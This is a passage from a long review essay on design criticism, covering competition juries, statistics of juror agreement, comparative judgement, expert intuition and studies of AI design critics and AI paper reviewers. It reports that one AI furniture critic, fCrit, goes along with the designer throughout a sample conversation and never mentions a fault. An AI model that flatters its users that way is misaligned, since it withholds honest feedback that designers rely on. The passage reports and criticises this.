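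The list in this experiment avoided some of the faults that Sadler describes. Nobody added up scores, and a reviewer who noticed something unexpected could file it under "Other". The list served as a reminder of where to look, which novices plausibly need more than experts do. But Krause, Garncarz and colleagues point out in *Critique style guide* that experts have to write such lists and that a list for one kind of design may not work for another. For example, "Personalize the dashboard" would be little help to someone reviewing the design of a school. Krause and colleagues therefore tried supporting reviewers with software that analyses the language of their feedback.

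### Published criteria in architectural competitions

Juries in architectural competitions choose buildings that clients intend to pay for, so a losing architect has good reason to ask how they decided. In public design contests, European Union procurement law requires the jury to judge entries on criteria published in advance. If critics can state some standards only after seeing the work, juries should find this rule hard to follow.

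*Design as Redesign in the Case of Architectural Competitions* (Jacobsen, Tryggestad and Harty, 2021) cites four studies of juries, which found that the criteria for choosing a winner emerged during the competition as jurors judged the designs. One of the studies was by Silberberger, who later studied public crits. The paper also cites research by Leentje Volker, who found that European procedures for specifying criteria in advance created tension with architects' artistic freedom. Competitors also interpret the brief differently, some as an instruction and others as a source of inspiration.

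Jacobsen and colleagues observed a 2011 competition for a large building on the former Carlsberg brewery site in Copenhagen. The brief listed four criteria: the overall architectural idea, the organisation and process, feasibility within the budget and schedule, and the team's fee. Jurors can compare fees directly, and specialists can estimate building costs. But "overall architectural idea" is only a topic, so jurors have to decide for themselves what would make one idea better than another.

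The teams also faced a conflict that the four criteria didn't mention. An earlier master plan had proposed a dense district of small buildings, with streets and squares inspired by an eighteenth-century map of Rome. Then a university college with 10,000 students became the main tenant and needed 54,000 square metres in a single complex. Each of the four teams met the jury in three workshops while still designing. One team turned the map on its side and used it to shape the spaces where the huge building would meet its surroundings, both at ground level and higher up.

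A juror who had seen that proposal could ask how well each design connected the large building to the small-scale district around it. This standard is much more precise than "overall architectural idea", and the organisers could hardly have written it in those terms before anyone had proposed a way to connect the two. The workshops gave standards more time to develop than an anonymous competition would, where jurors never speak to the architects. Jacobsen and colleagues also focus on one team's first workshop, so their account is better evidence of how a standard takes shape than of how the jury chose a winner.

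Even criteria that jurors understand in advance may be difficult to combine. In *Competition Juries as Intercultural Spaces*, a study of Canadian competitions, Cucuzzella contrasts an environmental expert, who evaluates measurements, with an architect, who judges spaces and how people experience them. If an organiser assigned 30 per cent of the marks to energy use and 30 per cent to spatial quality, the jurors would still have to decide how much extra heating to accept for a beautiful entrance hall.

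A rule against new criteria is meant to stop a juror who already prefers one entry from announcing that its best feature matters most. Broad headings give little protection, since almost any preference will fit under "overall architectural idea". A jury could protect competitors better by writing down each new criterion when it arises and applying it to every entry, including those it has already rejected. In Copenhagen, the jury would have had to go back to the other three designs and ask how their edges met the small streets.

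## Do judges agree, and are they right?

A jury that applies every criterion to every entry may still choose a different winner than another jury would. Two juries that choose the same winner can both be wrong, so agreement and correctness need separate evidence.

### How closely jurors agree

Santos (2020), in *Examining the Value of Jury Critique for Architectural Design Studio Courses*, compared the scores that jurors and teachers gave to second-year architecture projects at the University of the Philippines. The study covered 109 students over three semesters and left out anyone whose jury was incomplete. Each student had three minutes to present and twelve to answer questions. The jurors taught at the same college but had no part in the course. They filled in a score sheet with five equally weighted categories, such as "Responsiveness to Site & Context". The teachers later expanded the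 sheet to ten categories. Because the jurors had explicit criteria, their scores can't show how well a jury agrees without them.

Santos calls the jury "valid" when its average score did not differ significantly from the teachers' score, which was true for three of the six projects. He calls it "reliable" when the jurors' scores did not differ significantly from one another, which was true for three of the five projects he could test.

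Neither result is good evidence of agreement, because the tests compare averages. Suppose one juror gives four students 60, 70, 80 and 90, and another gives the same students 90, 80, 70 and 60. Both average 75, so the test finds no difference, even though the jurors rank the students in opposite orders. Two jurors who rank every student in the same order could still fail the test if one always gives five marks less than the other. Differences are also harder to detect in small groups, so a study with few students tends to find that juries are reliable. For two of the five projects, the jurors passed the test in one class but failed it when Santos combined both classes.

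His comparison of separate categories is more informative. On both projects where he made it, the jurors' scores differed significantly for the student's process but not for design or presentation. This is plausible, since the jurors could see the boards and models but had to rely on the student's account of how the design developed.

Of the six jurors who answered a survey, only two thought their total scores should ideally be close. One juror wrote that a jury's function is sometimes "to look at a project in a different light". This view is reasonable if the jury is there to advise, because a second critic who repeats the first adds little, but it is harder to defend if the scores count towards a grade, as they did here.

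A correlation is a better measure of agreement about which works are best. It runs from −1, when two judges put the works in opposite orders, through 0, when their scores are unrelated, to 1. The two opposed jurors above would have a correlation of −1, and the strict juror and the lenient colleague would have a correlation of 1.

### Ranking works in pairs

Comparative judgement avoids the problem of strict and lenient judges by having them choose the better of two works instead of giving marks. The psychologist Louis Thurstone set out the principle in 1927, and Alastair Pollitt, a British assessment researcher, later applied it to school examinations. Kimbell (2021), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, quotes Pollitt's argument that a judge's personal standard "cancels out" in a comparison. A strict judge may think two libraries are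 poor and a lenient one may think both are good, but they can still choose the same library. Judges also avoid adding up scores for separate criteria, which was Sadler's main complaint about rubrics.

Each work goes through a dozen or more comparisons, with different opponents and different judges. A computer then gives every work a number for its estimated quality, choosing the numbers that best fit the results. If work A has quality a and work B has quality b, the usual model is:

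P(A beats B) = e^(a − b) / (1 + e^(a − b))

Here e is the constant 2.718. The probability depends only on the difference between the two qualities. If they are equal, each work has a probability of one half of being judged better. If A's quality is 0.69 units higher, the odds are two to one in its favour. Statisticians call these units logits.

Suppose judges compare libraries A and B twelve times and A wins eight, so the odds are two to one. They compare B and C twelve times and B wins nine, so the odds are three to one. If we set B's quality at 0, A's is 0.69 and C's is −1.10. The gap between A and C is 1.79, so the formula gives A a 0.86 probability of beating C, or six wins in seven, even though nobody has compared the two. Judges therefore need to see only a small fraction of the possible pairs.

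The model assumes that all the judges place the works on one scale. But half of them might care mainly about daylight and the other half about how the building meets the street. Then library A could usually beat B, B could usually beat C, and C could usually beat A. The model cannot represent this, so it treats the contradictions as chance and puts the three libraries close together. The result looks like a consensus that they are about equally good, which may not be what any judge thinks.

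### Admitting students at Delft

Van den Heuvel and Bohm (2023), in *Exploring The Reliability, Time Efficiency, And Fairness Of Comparative Judgement*, tested comparative judgement on applications to study architecture at Delft University of Technology. Each of 820 applicants submitted two drawings and a text. Two teachers from a pool of 43 scored each submission out of 30 with a rubric. Agreement between the two was .46, on a measure where 1 means identical scores, which Van den Heuvel and Bohm call poor. Afterwards, 13 of the teachers volunteered to judge a random sample of 40 submissions again, making 25 comparisons each. The resulting ranking had a reliability of .61, slightly below the .7 the researchers had planned for.

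The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that comparison is more reliable than a rubric. The .46 measures how closely one assessor's scores match another's. The .61 is the reliability of a ranking that pools around fifteen comparisons of each work, and pooling improves reliability because the judges' individual quirks partly cancel. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates that if one judge has reliability r, the average of k judges has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). If .46 is the figure for a single Delft assessor, the average of two has a reliability of 0.92 / 1.46, or .63. Since two teachers scored every applicant, the rubric procedure may have been as reliable as the ranking. Van den Heuvel and Bohm acknowledge that they used different measures, but they still describe comparative judgement as the more reliable method.

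The two methods' rankings correlated at .60. Comparative judgement would have turned away four of the 21 sampled applicants the university had admitted, and accepted four of the 19 it had refused. A random ranking would have reversed about ten decisions in each group, so the methods agreed much better than chance. But the outcome depended on the method for one applicant in five. Most of this disagreement could be due to chance, because two rankings with reliabilities of about .6 are unlikely to correlate above about .6 even when they measure the same quality.

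The correlation was only .22 within the admitted group and .37 within the refused group. Neither is statistically significant, though groups of about twenty are too small to rule out a moderate relationship. The two methods can probably separate strong applicants from weak ones. There is little evidence that they agree about applicants of similar quality, and that agreement matters most near the line between admission and refusal.

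Many of the judges looked only at the drawings and skipped the text when comparing pairs. They averaged 27 minutes for 25 comparisons, whereas scoring 32 to 67 submissions with the rubric had taken them between one and twelve hours. Most of the teachers still thought the rubric was fairer and more reliable, partly because they had spent longer on each applicant with it.

### Does putting works side by side help?

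Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, tested whether people judge better when they compare. They used 150 English essays by 16-year-olds. One group of examiners had compared the essays in pairs, and 17 other markers had each marked all of them in the ordinary way. Benton and Gallacher turned the marks into imaginary comparisons. If a marker had given one essay 25 and another 22, the first won. They used the same kind of statistical model to rank the essays from the real and the imaginary comparisons, then checked both rankings against the students' English coursework marks.

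The ranking from real comparisons had a correlation of .57 with the coursework marks, compared with .56 for the ranking from imaginary comparisons and .48 for a single marker's raw marks. The advantage over a single marker therefore came from using a model to combine many judgements of each essay, not from seeing two essays together. The comparisons took about as much time as marking every essay three times, but predicted coursework marks only about as well as marking each one twice.

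A jury could get much of the same benefit if more jurors scored the projects independently and somebody adjusted for strict jurors. The result may not hold for all kinds of work. These essays all answered the same question, whereas some Delft teachers found the drawings hard to compare because they showed different buildings.

### How clever pairing inflated the figures

Comparative judgement became practical on a large scale through e-scape, a project at Goldsmiths, University of London, to assess design and technology in schools. In an early trial, six judges shared twenty paper portfolios and often had to wait for one that another judge was reading. The researchers then put the portfolios online. According to Kimbell, who worked on the project, 28 judges made 3,416 comparisons between 357 portfolios from 17 schools. Each portfolio recorded seven hours of work on the same design task. These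 comparisons covered fewer than 6 per cent of the possible pairs, and the reported reliability was .95.

That figure comes from comparing the spread of the works along the scale with the uncertainty in each work's position. Reliability is 1 − (uncertainty / spread)². In e-scape, the spread was almost 3 logits and the uncertainty about 0.67, which gives .95.

The judges needed so few comparisons because the software chose the pairs adaptively, matching portfolios that had done about equally well so far. Comparing an excellent portfolio with a terrible one adds almost no information. The information in a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first work wins, so it is greatest when the works are evenly matched. The software aimed for odds of two to one, which make the judge's choice easier and still provide about 90 per cent of the maximum information.

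But adaptive pairing can make a ranking look more reliable than it is. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that it can produce a reliability above .8 from random data. If every judge tossed a coin, some portfolios would win their first few comparisons by luck. The software would then pair these mostly with each other, so there would be few comparisons with the early losers to show that the two groups are equally good. The quality estimates for the two groups would move further apart, and the reliability formula would count the extra spread as real differences in quality.

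The same thing happens with real judges. When examiners compared the 150 English essays, adaptive pairing gave a reliability of .97 and random pairing gave .72, but random pairing predicted the students' coursework slightly better. Kimbell describes another set of essays, from the International Baccalaureate, for which the software calculated a reliability of .95. When two separate teams of judges ranked those essays, their rankings correlated at only .64.

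The software's developers responded by pairing works that were further apart and recommending at least 12 to 15 rounds of judging before trusting the figure. Bramley accepted that this would remove the inflation, but asked whether adaptive pairing was worthwhile when random pairing needs only some extra rounds. The e-scape result predates the correction, and Kimbell doesn't report a second team ranking the 357 portfolios, so .95 is probably too high by an unknown amount. The Delft study also used adaptive pairing, which is another reason to be cautious about its .61.

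### Agreement without understanding

Using two independent teams is a much safer check. Jones and Alcock (2014) did this with a mathematics test in *Peer assessment without assessment criteria*. First-year students at a British university wrote a page about the properties of an unusual function. The researchers asked 193 students, 20 experts and nine novices to compare pairs of answers and say which showed better conceptual understanding. The experts were mathematics lecturers and postgraduates, and the novices were social science postgraduates who had never studied calculus. None had criteria to judge by, although the students had seen a list of suggestions, such as whether the explanations were convincing, when they prepared for the test.

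| Rankings compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One half of the experts with the other half | .86 |
| One half of the students with the other half | .72 |
| All students with all experts | .77 |
| Novices with all experts | .64 |

The experts agreed closely without a rubric, which supports the view that people can share an unwritten standard. The students did nearly as well, despite temptations to judge unfairly. In 29 comparisons, the software accidentally showed students their own answer, and they preferred it every time. Jones and Alcock removed those results.

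The novices couldn't tell whether an answer was mathematically correct, and in interviews they explained their choices by how the answers were set out. Their ranking was still fairly close to the experts', presumably because students who understood the function also tended to write longer and clearer answers. The size of the scanned file, a crude measure of length, correlated .45 with both the experts' and the novices' rankings.

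Jones and Alcock call agreement with the experts "validity", as is usual in research on peer assessment. But the novices show that people can agree with experts without seeing what the experts see. They would probably misjudge a long, neat answer that was false. A design jury has the same weakness if good designers usually draw well, because jurors could judge by the drawing and be right most of the time. In mathematics, an expert can at least prove that a claim about the function is false, while jurors who agree about a building have no such proof.

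### When experts agree and are wrong

Architects can be tested in the same way if the question has an answer that can be looked up. Brown and Gifford (2001), in *Architects Predict Lay Evaluations of Large Contemporary Buildings*, asked 25 architects with an average of 22 years in practice to predict how the public would rate 42 buildings from the 1980s and 1990s. Their average predictions had a reliability of .79, so another group of similar architects would probably have given much the same answers. But the predictions had a correlation of only .16 with the public's actual ratings, compared with .74 with a separate group of architects' own opinions of the buildings.

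The architects correctly predicted that the public would be more generous than architects, but they misjudged which buildings people would like. For the Disney headquarters in California, they predicted a rating of 2.44 out of 10, and the public gave it 7.26. Some architects did better than others, but the highest correlation between any one architect's predictions and the public's ratings was .47, and experience made no significant difference.

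The reliability of .79 is for the average of all 25 architects. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the agreement between any two of them was only about .13. Averaging cancelled most of their individual errors, but not their shared error of predicting other people's taste from an architect's, so adding more architects would have made the average more reliable but no more accurate.

None of this shows that the public was right about the buildings. An architect may reasonably think a popular building is bad. But architects and juries often make predictions about other people, for example that visitors will enjoy an entrance hall, and those predictions can be wrong however good the architect's taste is.

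### A building that a jury chose

The best-known attempt to check a jury's verdict against a finished building is Jack Nasar's *Design by Competition* (1999), which evaluates both the Wexner Center, an arts centre at Ohio State University, and the competition to design it. Nasar taught at the university. According to the Wexner Center for the Arts, the university appointed a nine-person jury in 1982 and wanted a designer of international renown who would rethink what an arts centre could be. Peter Eisenman's firm won against finalists including Cesar Pelli and Michael Graves, and the building opened in 1989.

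*The Losers' Club* (2008), a blog post about the book, summarises the findings. The building cost 270 per cent of the estimate and about four times as much per square foot as the average building on campus. Heating, cooling and maintenance cost about 30 per cent more. It leaked almost at once, and sunlight damaged the art. Visitors and staff disliked it. When Nasar showed the five final designs to people who didn't know the building, they rated Eisenman's next to last.

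Nasar also took winning designs from other major competitions and showed each one alongside another finalist to 50 architects and 50 non-architects. On average, both groups preferred the losers. The architects' answers suggest that a different panel would often have chosen a different winner. They don't show that the juries were wrong, and the architects may have known less than the jurors about each brief and budget.

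The leaks and heating bills are evidence about whether the jury was right, but they have limits too. An arts centre has to control temperature and light more carefully than a lecture hall does, so its heating bills would probably be above the campus average whoever designed it. Nobody built the other four designs, and one of them might also have leaked. A leak can come from poor detailing or construction, which jurors can't see in competition drawings. The overspending is stronger evidence against the jury's decision if the drawings already showed that the building would be hard to construct.

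Not all architects accepted Nasar's standard either. In a review of the book, Fawcett (2000) called it controversial and a crusade against "high architecture" that claims to speak for the people. The design won an award from the magazine *Progressive Architecture* (1989), and *Architectural Record* describes the building as a major milestone for deconstructivism, a style of deliberately fractured forms. The jury chose well if the university mainly wanted a famous building.

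The same problem arises with the Aronoff Center, another of Eisenman's buildings. The American Institute of Architects' *Aronoff Center* (2025) describes an evaluation in which most people rated the building poor for finding their way around. But according to Wolfgang Preiser, who studied the building, Eisenman had said he wanted to confuse people. An evaluation can show that people get lost, but someone still has to decide whether that is a fault.

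There is some evidence that expert opinion about architecture lasts. Vartanian, Vartanian and colleagues (2016), in *Revered Today, Loved Tomorrow*, used creativity ratings of 40 eminent American architects, made around 1960 by editors, academics and the architects themselves. Nearly fifty years later, the American Institute of Architects asked its members and then the public about their favourite buildings. Architects rated as more creative were more likely to have a building on each of the resulting lists.

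However, only seven of the 40 architects had a building on the members' list, and only five had one on the public's. The public could choose only from buildings that the members had already picked. High esteem around 1960 could also have brought an architect better commissions and more publicity, which would have helped make the buildings popular. And the raters were judging people with established careers, which is easier than judging an unbuilt design from a few drawings.

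### When to trust an expert's eye

Daniel Kahneman is known for studying the errors of intuitive judgement, and Gary Klein for studying experts whose intuitions work well. They tried to settle their disagreement in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They concluded that the quality of an intuition depends on how predictable the situation is and whether the person has had the chance to learn its regularities. A person's confidence doesn't show whether either condition is met. Fires develop in fairly regular ways, and firefighters soon find out whether they have judged one correctly. People who pick individual shares get plenty of feedback, but it contains little regularity for them to learn.

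Larrick and Feiler add in *Expertise in Decision Making* that the feedback has to be immediate and accurate. Experience alone isn't enough, which may be why years in practice didn't help Brown and Gifford's architects predict public taste.

Comparisons between experts and simple formulas suggest how serious the lack of feedback can be. A formula combines the facts about a case in the same way every time, for instance by adding up weighted scores, while an expert thinks the case over and reaches a verdict. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, reviewed 136 studies from many fields and found the formula almost always as accurate as the expert or more so. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which drew on 67 studies of mental health practitioners, found statistical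 methods only somewhat more accurate. *Expertise*, a set of notes on business decisions, points out that most of the fields where formulas did better lacked either regularity or good feedback. Admissions officers, for example, seldom see how their choices turn out.

These results count against trusting a jury just because it is experienced, but they don't show that a formula could replace one. Someone has to fit the formula to past outcomes, and as Sadler objected, a grade for design has no outcome to fit. At Delft, a formula could combine scores for the drawings and the text, using weights based on how earlier students had done on the course, but a teacher would still have to score the drawings. The university would also have results only for the applicants it had admitted, so it could never learn how many good ones it had refused.

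Formulas are most useful for the parts of a verdict that predict something measurable. If a juror thinks a reading room will overheat, an engineer can calculate its temperature from the size and direction of the windows, and the calculation should usually take precedence over the juror's impression. No such formula exists for whether the room is dignified.

### Feedback that comes too late

A chess master, to whom Schön compared Quist, plays thousands of games and finds out within hours whether a position was as good as it felt. The jurors who chose the design for the Wexner Center waited seven years for it to open. In that time, a juror may sit on dozens of other juries without learning anything from the first. The finished building is also hard to use as a test of the jury's decision, because the budget, the builder and the client's later decisions all affected it. It gives the jurors no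 information about how the losing designs would have turned out.

Usually, nobody collects the result. The National Academies' *Learning from Our Buildings* (2001) explains that in commercial property neither the architect's fee nor the running budget includes money for a post-occupancy evaluation, and that professionals don't want outsiders judging their work in a process they can't control. *Metropolis*, a design magazine, also reports that cost is the most commonly cited obstacle, but notes that a simple survey of occupants may take only a few hours to prepare, distribute and review. Most designers would consider that less costly than repeating the same mistake in their next building.

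Jurors do hear each other's opinions quickly. In the Philippine study, the jury's scores differed significantly from the teachers' on the first three projects but not on the last three. Santos suggests that the jurors and teachers may have learned one another's expectations over the three semesters. His tests can't confirm this, but we would expect people who discuss every project with their colleagues, and rarely hear from anyone who uses a finished building, to agree more each year whether or not their judgement improved.

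## Can an AI act as the critic?

A designer can show work to an AI at any hour and as often as they like, which a teacher with a whole studio of students can't offer. Some architecture students already use chatbots based on large language models this way, and researchers have built several tools specifically for critique. The evidence ranges from controlled experiments with professional designers to simulations without designers.

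### A crit without an audience

For *Student Perceptions of Large Language Models Use in Self-Reflection and Design Critique* (2026), Salazar Rodriguez, Joyce and colleagues surveyed 22 architecture students in Singapore and interviewed some of them. The students held ordinary typed conversations with chatbots. One asked the model to act as a strict architectural critic or as a user of the building. Another pasted in a jury transcript and asked for the main issues. Three-quarters used a model to interpret or reflect on their professors' feedback. For their own reflection, 58 per cent saw the model mainly as a discussion partner and only 6 per cent as a critic.

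Eighty-five per cent of students found a model's feedback clearer than a human tutor's, and 65 per cent preferred its emotional effect, but only 45 per cent found it more useful. One student felt less anxious asking an AI "stupid" questions than asking a professor. A student who would hide from a jury that her reading room overheats can ask a chatbot about it the night before without anyone thinking less of her.

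The advice she gets may not be good. Students complained of generic comments and references to buildings that don't exist. One said the model "cannot 'see' my design", so the student had to describe everything spatial in words. Many current models accept images, which removes part of that difficulty, but they may still misread a floor plan.

These are all students' opinions, and nobody assessed their designs. The study excluded anyone who had never used a language model for studio work. Its figures need some care because the paper puts the share of students who wanted a model mainly for reflection after a jury at 95 per cent in one place and 50 per cent in another. Salazar Rodriguez and colleagues warn that students who rely too heavily on a model may present better without improving their designs. If so, rehearsing privately with a model could make a jury's verdict less accurate.

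### Tools built for critique

CritiqueCrew, a plugin for Figma, has had the most thorough test. Designers use Figma to lay out screens for apps and websites. *CritiqueCrew* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how the plugin converts the design file into a structured list of elements, with their text, position, size and colour. The plugin sends this list, not a picture of the screen, to three modules that run on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. One module is instructed to comment as a user-experience specialist, one as a product manager and one as an engineer.

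A coordinating module then groups the comments, puts the most severe first and flags conflicts. If one role recommends the brand colour for a button and another flags the contrast as too low, the designer sees both arguments and decides. The designer can also question any of the roles, preview a fix and apply it with a click.

Chen and colleagues gave 24 professional designers 20 minutes to fix screens with about 16 planted faults. The designers fixed 9.6 faults on average with CritiqueCrew and 8.0 with SpecAI, an existing plugin that produces a fixed list of problems. Three senior designers, who didn't know which tool had been used, rated the CritiqueCrew results 5.2 out of 7 and the SpecAI results 4.3. In a second experiment, 24 other designers fixed 11.1 faults with the three-role version and 9.9 with a version that gave all the instructions to a single GPT-4o. The results were rated 5.8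 and 5.0 respectively.

This is evidence that CritiqueCrew leads to better designs, but the test conditions favoured it. The researchers chose faults to match the three roles it is organised around. The single-model version also lacked the separate coordinator, which may account for some of the difference. Nobody compared CritiqueCrew with a human critic.

The designers' ratings were less stable than the experts'. Designers gave the three-role version 3.8 out of 5 for trust in the first experiment but 2.9 in the second, about what SpecAI had received in the first. The two experiments used different people and screens, but the ratings probably also depended on which other tool the designers had just tried.

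Critsly, a tool from the Singapore University of Technology and Design, is closer to a studio pin-up. Students put images, notes and a statement of their intentions on a shared board. The software passes structured information about the board to a language model, which comments from a chosen perspective, guides the student's reflection and helps turn the comments into a plan. A mode for architecture classes, StudioCrit, also labels each comment by topic and by the kind of thinking it seems to show, such as "Analysing" or "Creating".

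The published results come from simulation. Kadir (2026), in *Critsly and StudioCrit*, reports 109 labelled comments from three imaginary studios and 56 from a rehearsal with 50 disposable accounts. The software classed about four-fifths of the comments as higher-order thinking, but no human coders checked the labels, and the dashboard marked 46 of the 56 rehearsal comments as needing review. Kadir says these results show only that the software runs, not whether it fully understands the drawings on a board. It is not yet known whether students who use it learn more or design better.

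Nguyen and Vigliensoni (2025) built a furniture critic, fCrit, on Schön's ideas about reflection. Their paper includes a sample conversation about a bentwood armchair from around 1900. When the designer calls the chair "noodle-y", fCrit connects the word to the continuous curves and asks whether their smoothness or their repetition makes the chair playful. Petra, who knew that her shape was wrong but couldn't say why, might have welcomed this kind of help. But throughout the sample, fCrit goes along with the designer and never mentions a fault. A classic chair may have few faults, but Quist didn't hesitate to call part of Petra's plan horrible. Nguyen and Vigliensoni had not yet tested fCrit with users.

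*VizCrit* (2026) gives a reason not to rely on users' own sense of progress. In this experiment, 36 novices received automated comments on their layouts. Those who got suggested solutions ended up with fewer design faults than those who got textbook principles, and they considered themselves more creative, but experts found no significant difference in the creativity of the work.

### Do AI scores match designers' scores?

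An AI that gives the verdict should agree with good designers. On narrow questions, it agrees with them closely. In *Design Anything, Design at Scale* (2026), an AI judge decided whether two images showed the same subject and whether a set of designs was consistent. On both questions, its agreement with designers was about .89 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The two designers agreed with each other about as closely. But the researchers left out every item on which the designers disagreed, which probably removed the hardest cases.

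Agreement is lower on which design is better. *FLOORA* (2026) describes an AI judge that compared pictures of floor layouts and matched architects' preferences in 77.5 per cent of about 10,000 pairs, where guessing would give about 50 per cent. The preferences seem to come from architects' corrections, and recognising a corrected layout is presumably easier than choosing between two competent ones.

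In *Can Vision Language Models Assess Graphic Design Aesthetics?* (2026), the best model, GPT-5, judged aesthetic quality with about 73 per cent accuracy. Newer models may do better. The models were generally worse at locating flaws. This is a serious weakness in a critic, because a designer needs to know which part to change.

An AI's scores on a scale can also differ from people's. *TO-Agents* (2026) compared an AI judge with four people who rated structural designs from 1 to 5. In one set, 89 per cent of the AI's scores fell between 2 and 4, and designs that people considered poor often got a 3. *neuralCAD-Edit* (2026) found only a limited correlation between AI and human ratings of edits to three-dimensional computer models. The average of five human raters had a reliability of .88, which by the Spearman–Brown formula means about .59 for one rater. Individuals therefore disagreed a good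 deal, but they had enough in common to produce a stable average, which the AI's ratings largely failed to match.

Comparisons of written critiques give conflicting results. In *PerceptUI* (2026), human designers' critiques of app screens were better than those from every AI method tested. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026), the two strongest models' critiques of photographs beat the human critique in most pairs. But that study used four AI models as judges, including GPT-5.5, one of the two winners. When weaker models wrote the critiques, whether the human or the AI won depended on which model was judging.

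### Critiques that help a human judge

An AI can also supply comments and leave the verdict to a person. AI developers are interested in this because people increasingly have to judge AI-written work that they can't easily check. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of annotated errors for research on the problem, cites two early experiments, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* and *LLM critics help catch LLM bugs* (2024). The second introduced CriticGPT, which looked for bugs in code written by another model. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. Finding more real faults also meant inventing more false ones.

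Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked people to check whether sentences written by the Gemini model were accurate, with help from an AI fact-checker. They concentrated on sentences where the fact-checker had low confidence. When its verdict was correct, raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for raters without help. When its verdict was wrong, raters who saw all three did significantly worse than those without help. Showing only the search results and quoted evidence raised accuracy to 79 per cent when the verdict was correct and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong.

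In Isenberg's terms, the safer kind of help directed the raters' attention and left the conclusion to them. Once the raters had more practice, this help no longer made a difference, and showing them everything, including the AI's confidence, reduced their accuracy. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar pattern. Seeing an AI's output raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points when the AI was right and made no significant difference when it was wrong.

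The tasks in these experiments have correct answers, which most design problems don't. Reviewing scientific papers is closer to design critique, since a reviewer has to decide what matters as well as what is wrong. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to assess 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. A criticism was correct if it was clear and the problem existed. The last column counts only correct criticisms that were also significant and well supported.

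| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human on each paper | 92% | 48% |
| Lowest-rated human on each paper | 79% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |

Between 14 and 18 per cent of the AI criticisms were wrong or unclear. That is about twice the rate of the best human reviewers but slightly below that of the worst. The exact rate is uncertain, because two scientists who assessed the same criticism disagreed 14 per cent of the time about whether it was correct. The AI reviewers could make only five criticisms each, while human reviews averaged about nine. Kim and colleagues consider this limit a stricter test for the AI, but it may have helped the AI, since a reviewer limited to five points will probably leave out the weakest.

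AI models do much worse under a stricter standard. In *PaperCritic* (2026), Ryu, Cho and colleagues counted a criticism only if it was sound and raised at least a moderate concern about a paper's main claims. On papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, only 24 to 36 per cent of the leading models' criticisms qualified. The rest included minor points as well as false ones. Claude Opus 5 covered 74 per cent of the known serious problems according to one AI grader and 54 per cent according to another, but fewer than a third of its criticisms met the standard. Someone would have to pick out the good ones, which is hard for a student who doesn't yet know what matters in a design.

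Experienced reviewers may read AI critiques and keep their own opinion. At the AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence, each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one AI review, clearly labelled and without a score. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and chairs. Respondents rated the AI reviews above human ones for finding technical errors, but thought them more likely to exaggerate minor issues and contain errors. Among reviewers and chairs, 47 per cent said the AI had raised problems that a person would have struggled to catch, and 49 per cent said it had missed some that a person would probably have caught. Only 14 per cent said it had changed their evaluation.

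In Kim and colleagues' study, about a quarter of the AI criticisms raised something that no human reviewer had mentioned. But although the models came from three different companies, two AI reviewers made the same criticism in 21 per cent of the pairs compared, while two humans did so in 3 per cent. A second AI therefore adds less variety than a second person would. CritiqueCrew's three roles all run on the same model, so agreement among them doesn't amount to three independent opinions.

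Reading the same AI critique might make human judges' ratings more alike. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a trial in which four people read the same AI critique of a paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. Its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. A trial with four people and one paper is too small to establish the effect. If the effect is real, a jury that read an AI's comments before a presentation would look more reliable without necessarily being more accurate.

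### Reading a drawing and answering for a verdict

Quist's drawing showed only five-foot steps, but he saw nooks for children in them. A language model given a description containing "five feet" and "elementary school" might well suggest a nook, but somebody would first have had to notice that the height mattered. None of these experiments tested whether an AI can notice such things in an architect's drawing. The test of FLOORA's judge comes closest, because the judge's explanations cover circulation and proportions, but the 77.5 per cent figure measures only its preferences, not whether those explanations were right.

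An AI's verdict also probably can't carry the same weight as a juror's, because a student who asks for a strict critic can then ask for a kinder one, or keep asking until they like the answer. That control makes private rehearsal comfortable but the praise less meaningful.

The people who build these systems mostly leave the decision to someone else. The AAAI reviews contained no recommendation, CritiqueCrew leaves conflicts for the designer to resolve, and Ryu and colleagues say PaperCritic's reviews should not be the sole basis for accepting a paper. One of the Singapore students gave a more practical reason to put professors first, since they do the grading.

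Human jurors don't always answer for their verdicts either, as the Wexner Center's leaks and overspending showed. But a student can ask a juror to defend a harsh judgement, and a school can stop inviting jurors whose advice keeps turning out badly. If a school let an AI fail a project, a teacher would still have to explain the decision to the student. To do that honestly, the teacher would have to judge the project too.

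## How well do people judge AI-produced research and plans?

A student who asks a chatbot to criticise her library already knows the design, because she made it. People who review AI-produced research have to judge work they didn't make, and sometimes they couldn't produce anything like it. The most useful evidence comes from cases where experts judged a plan on paper and somebody then carried it out, which allowed a check on the experts' verdict that wasn't possible with Petra's school.

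### Ideas before and after someone tried them

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to each carry out a different idea in natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with human language. They assigned the ideas at random within each researcher's preferred topics, giving 19 researchers a human idea and 24 an AI idea. The ideas came from an earlier study in which experts had scored proposals without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote them. The AI was an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

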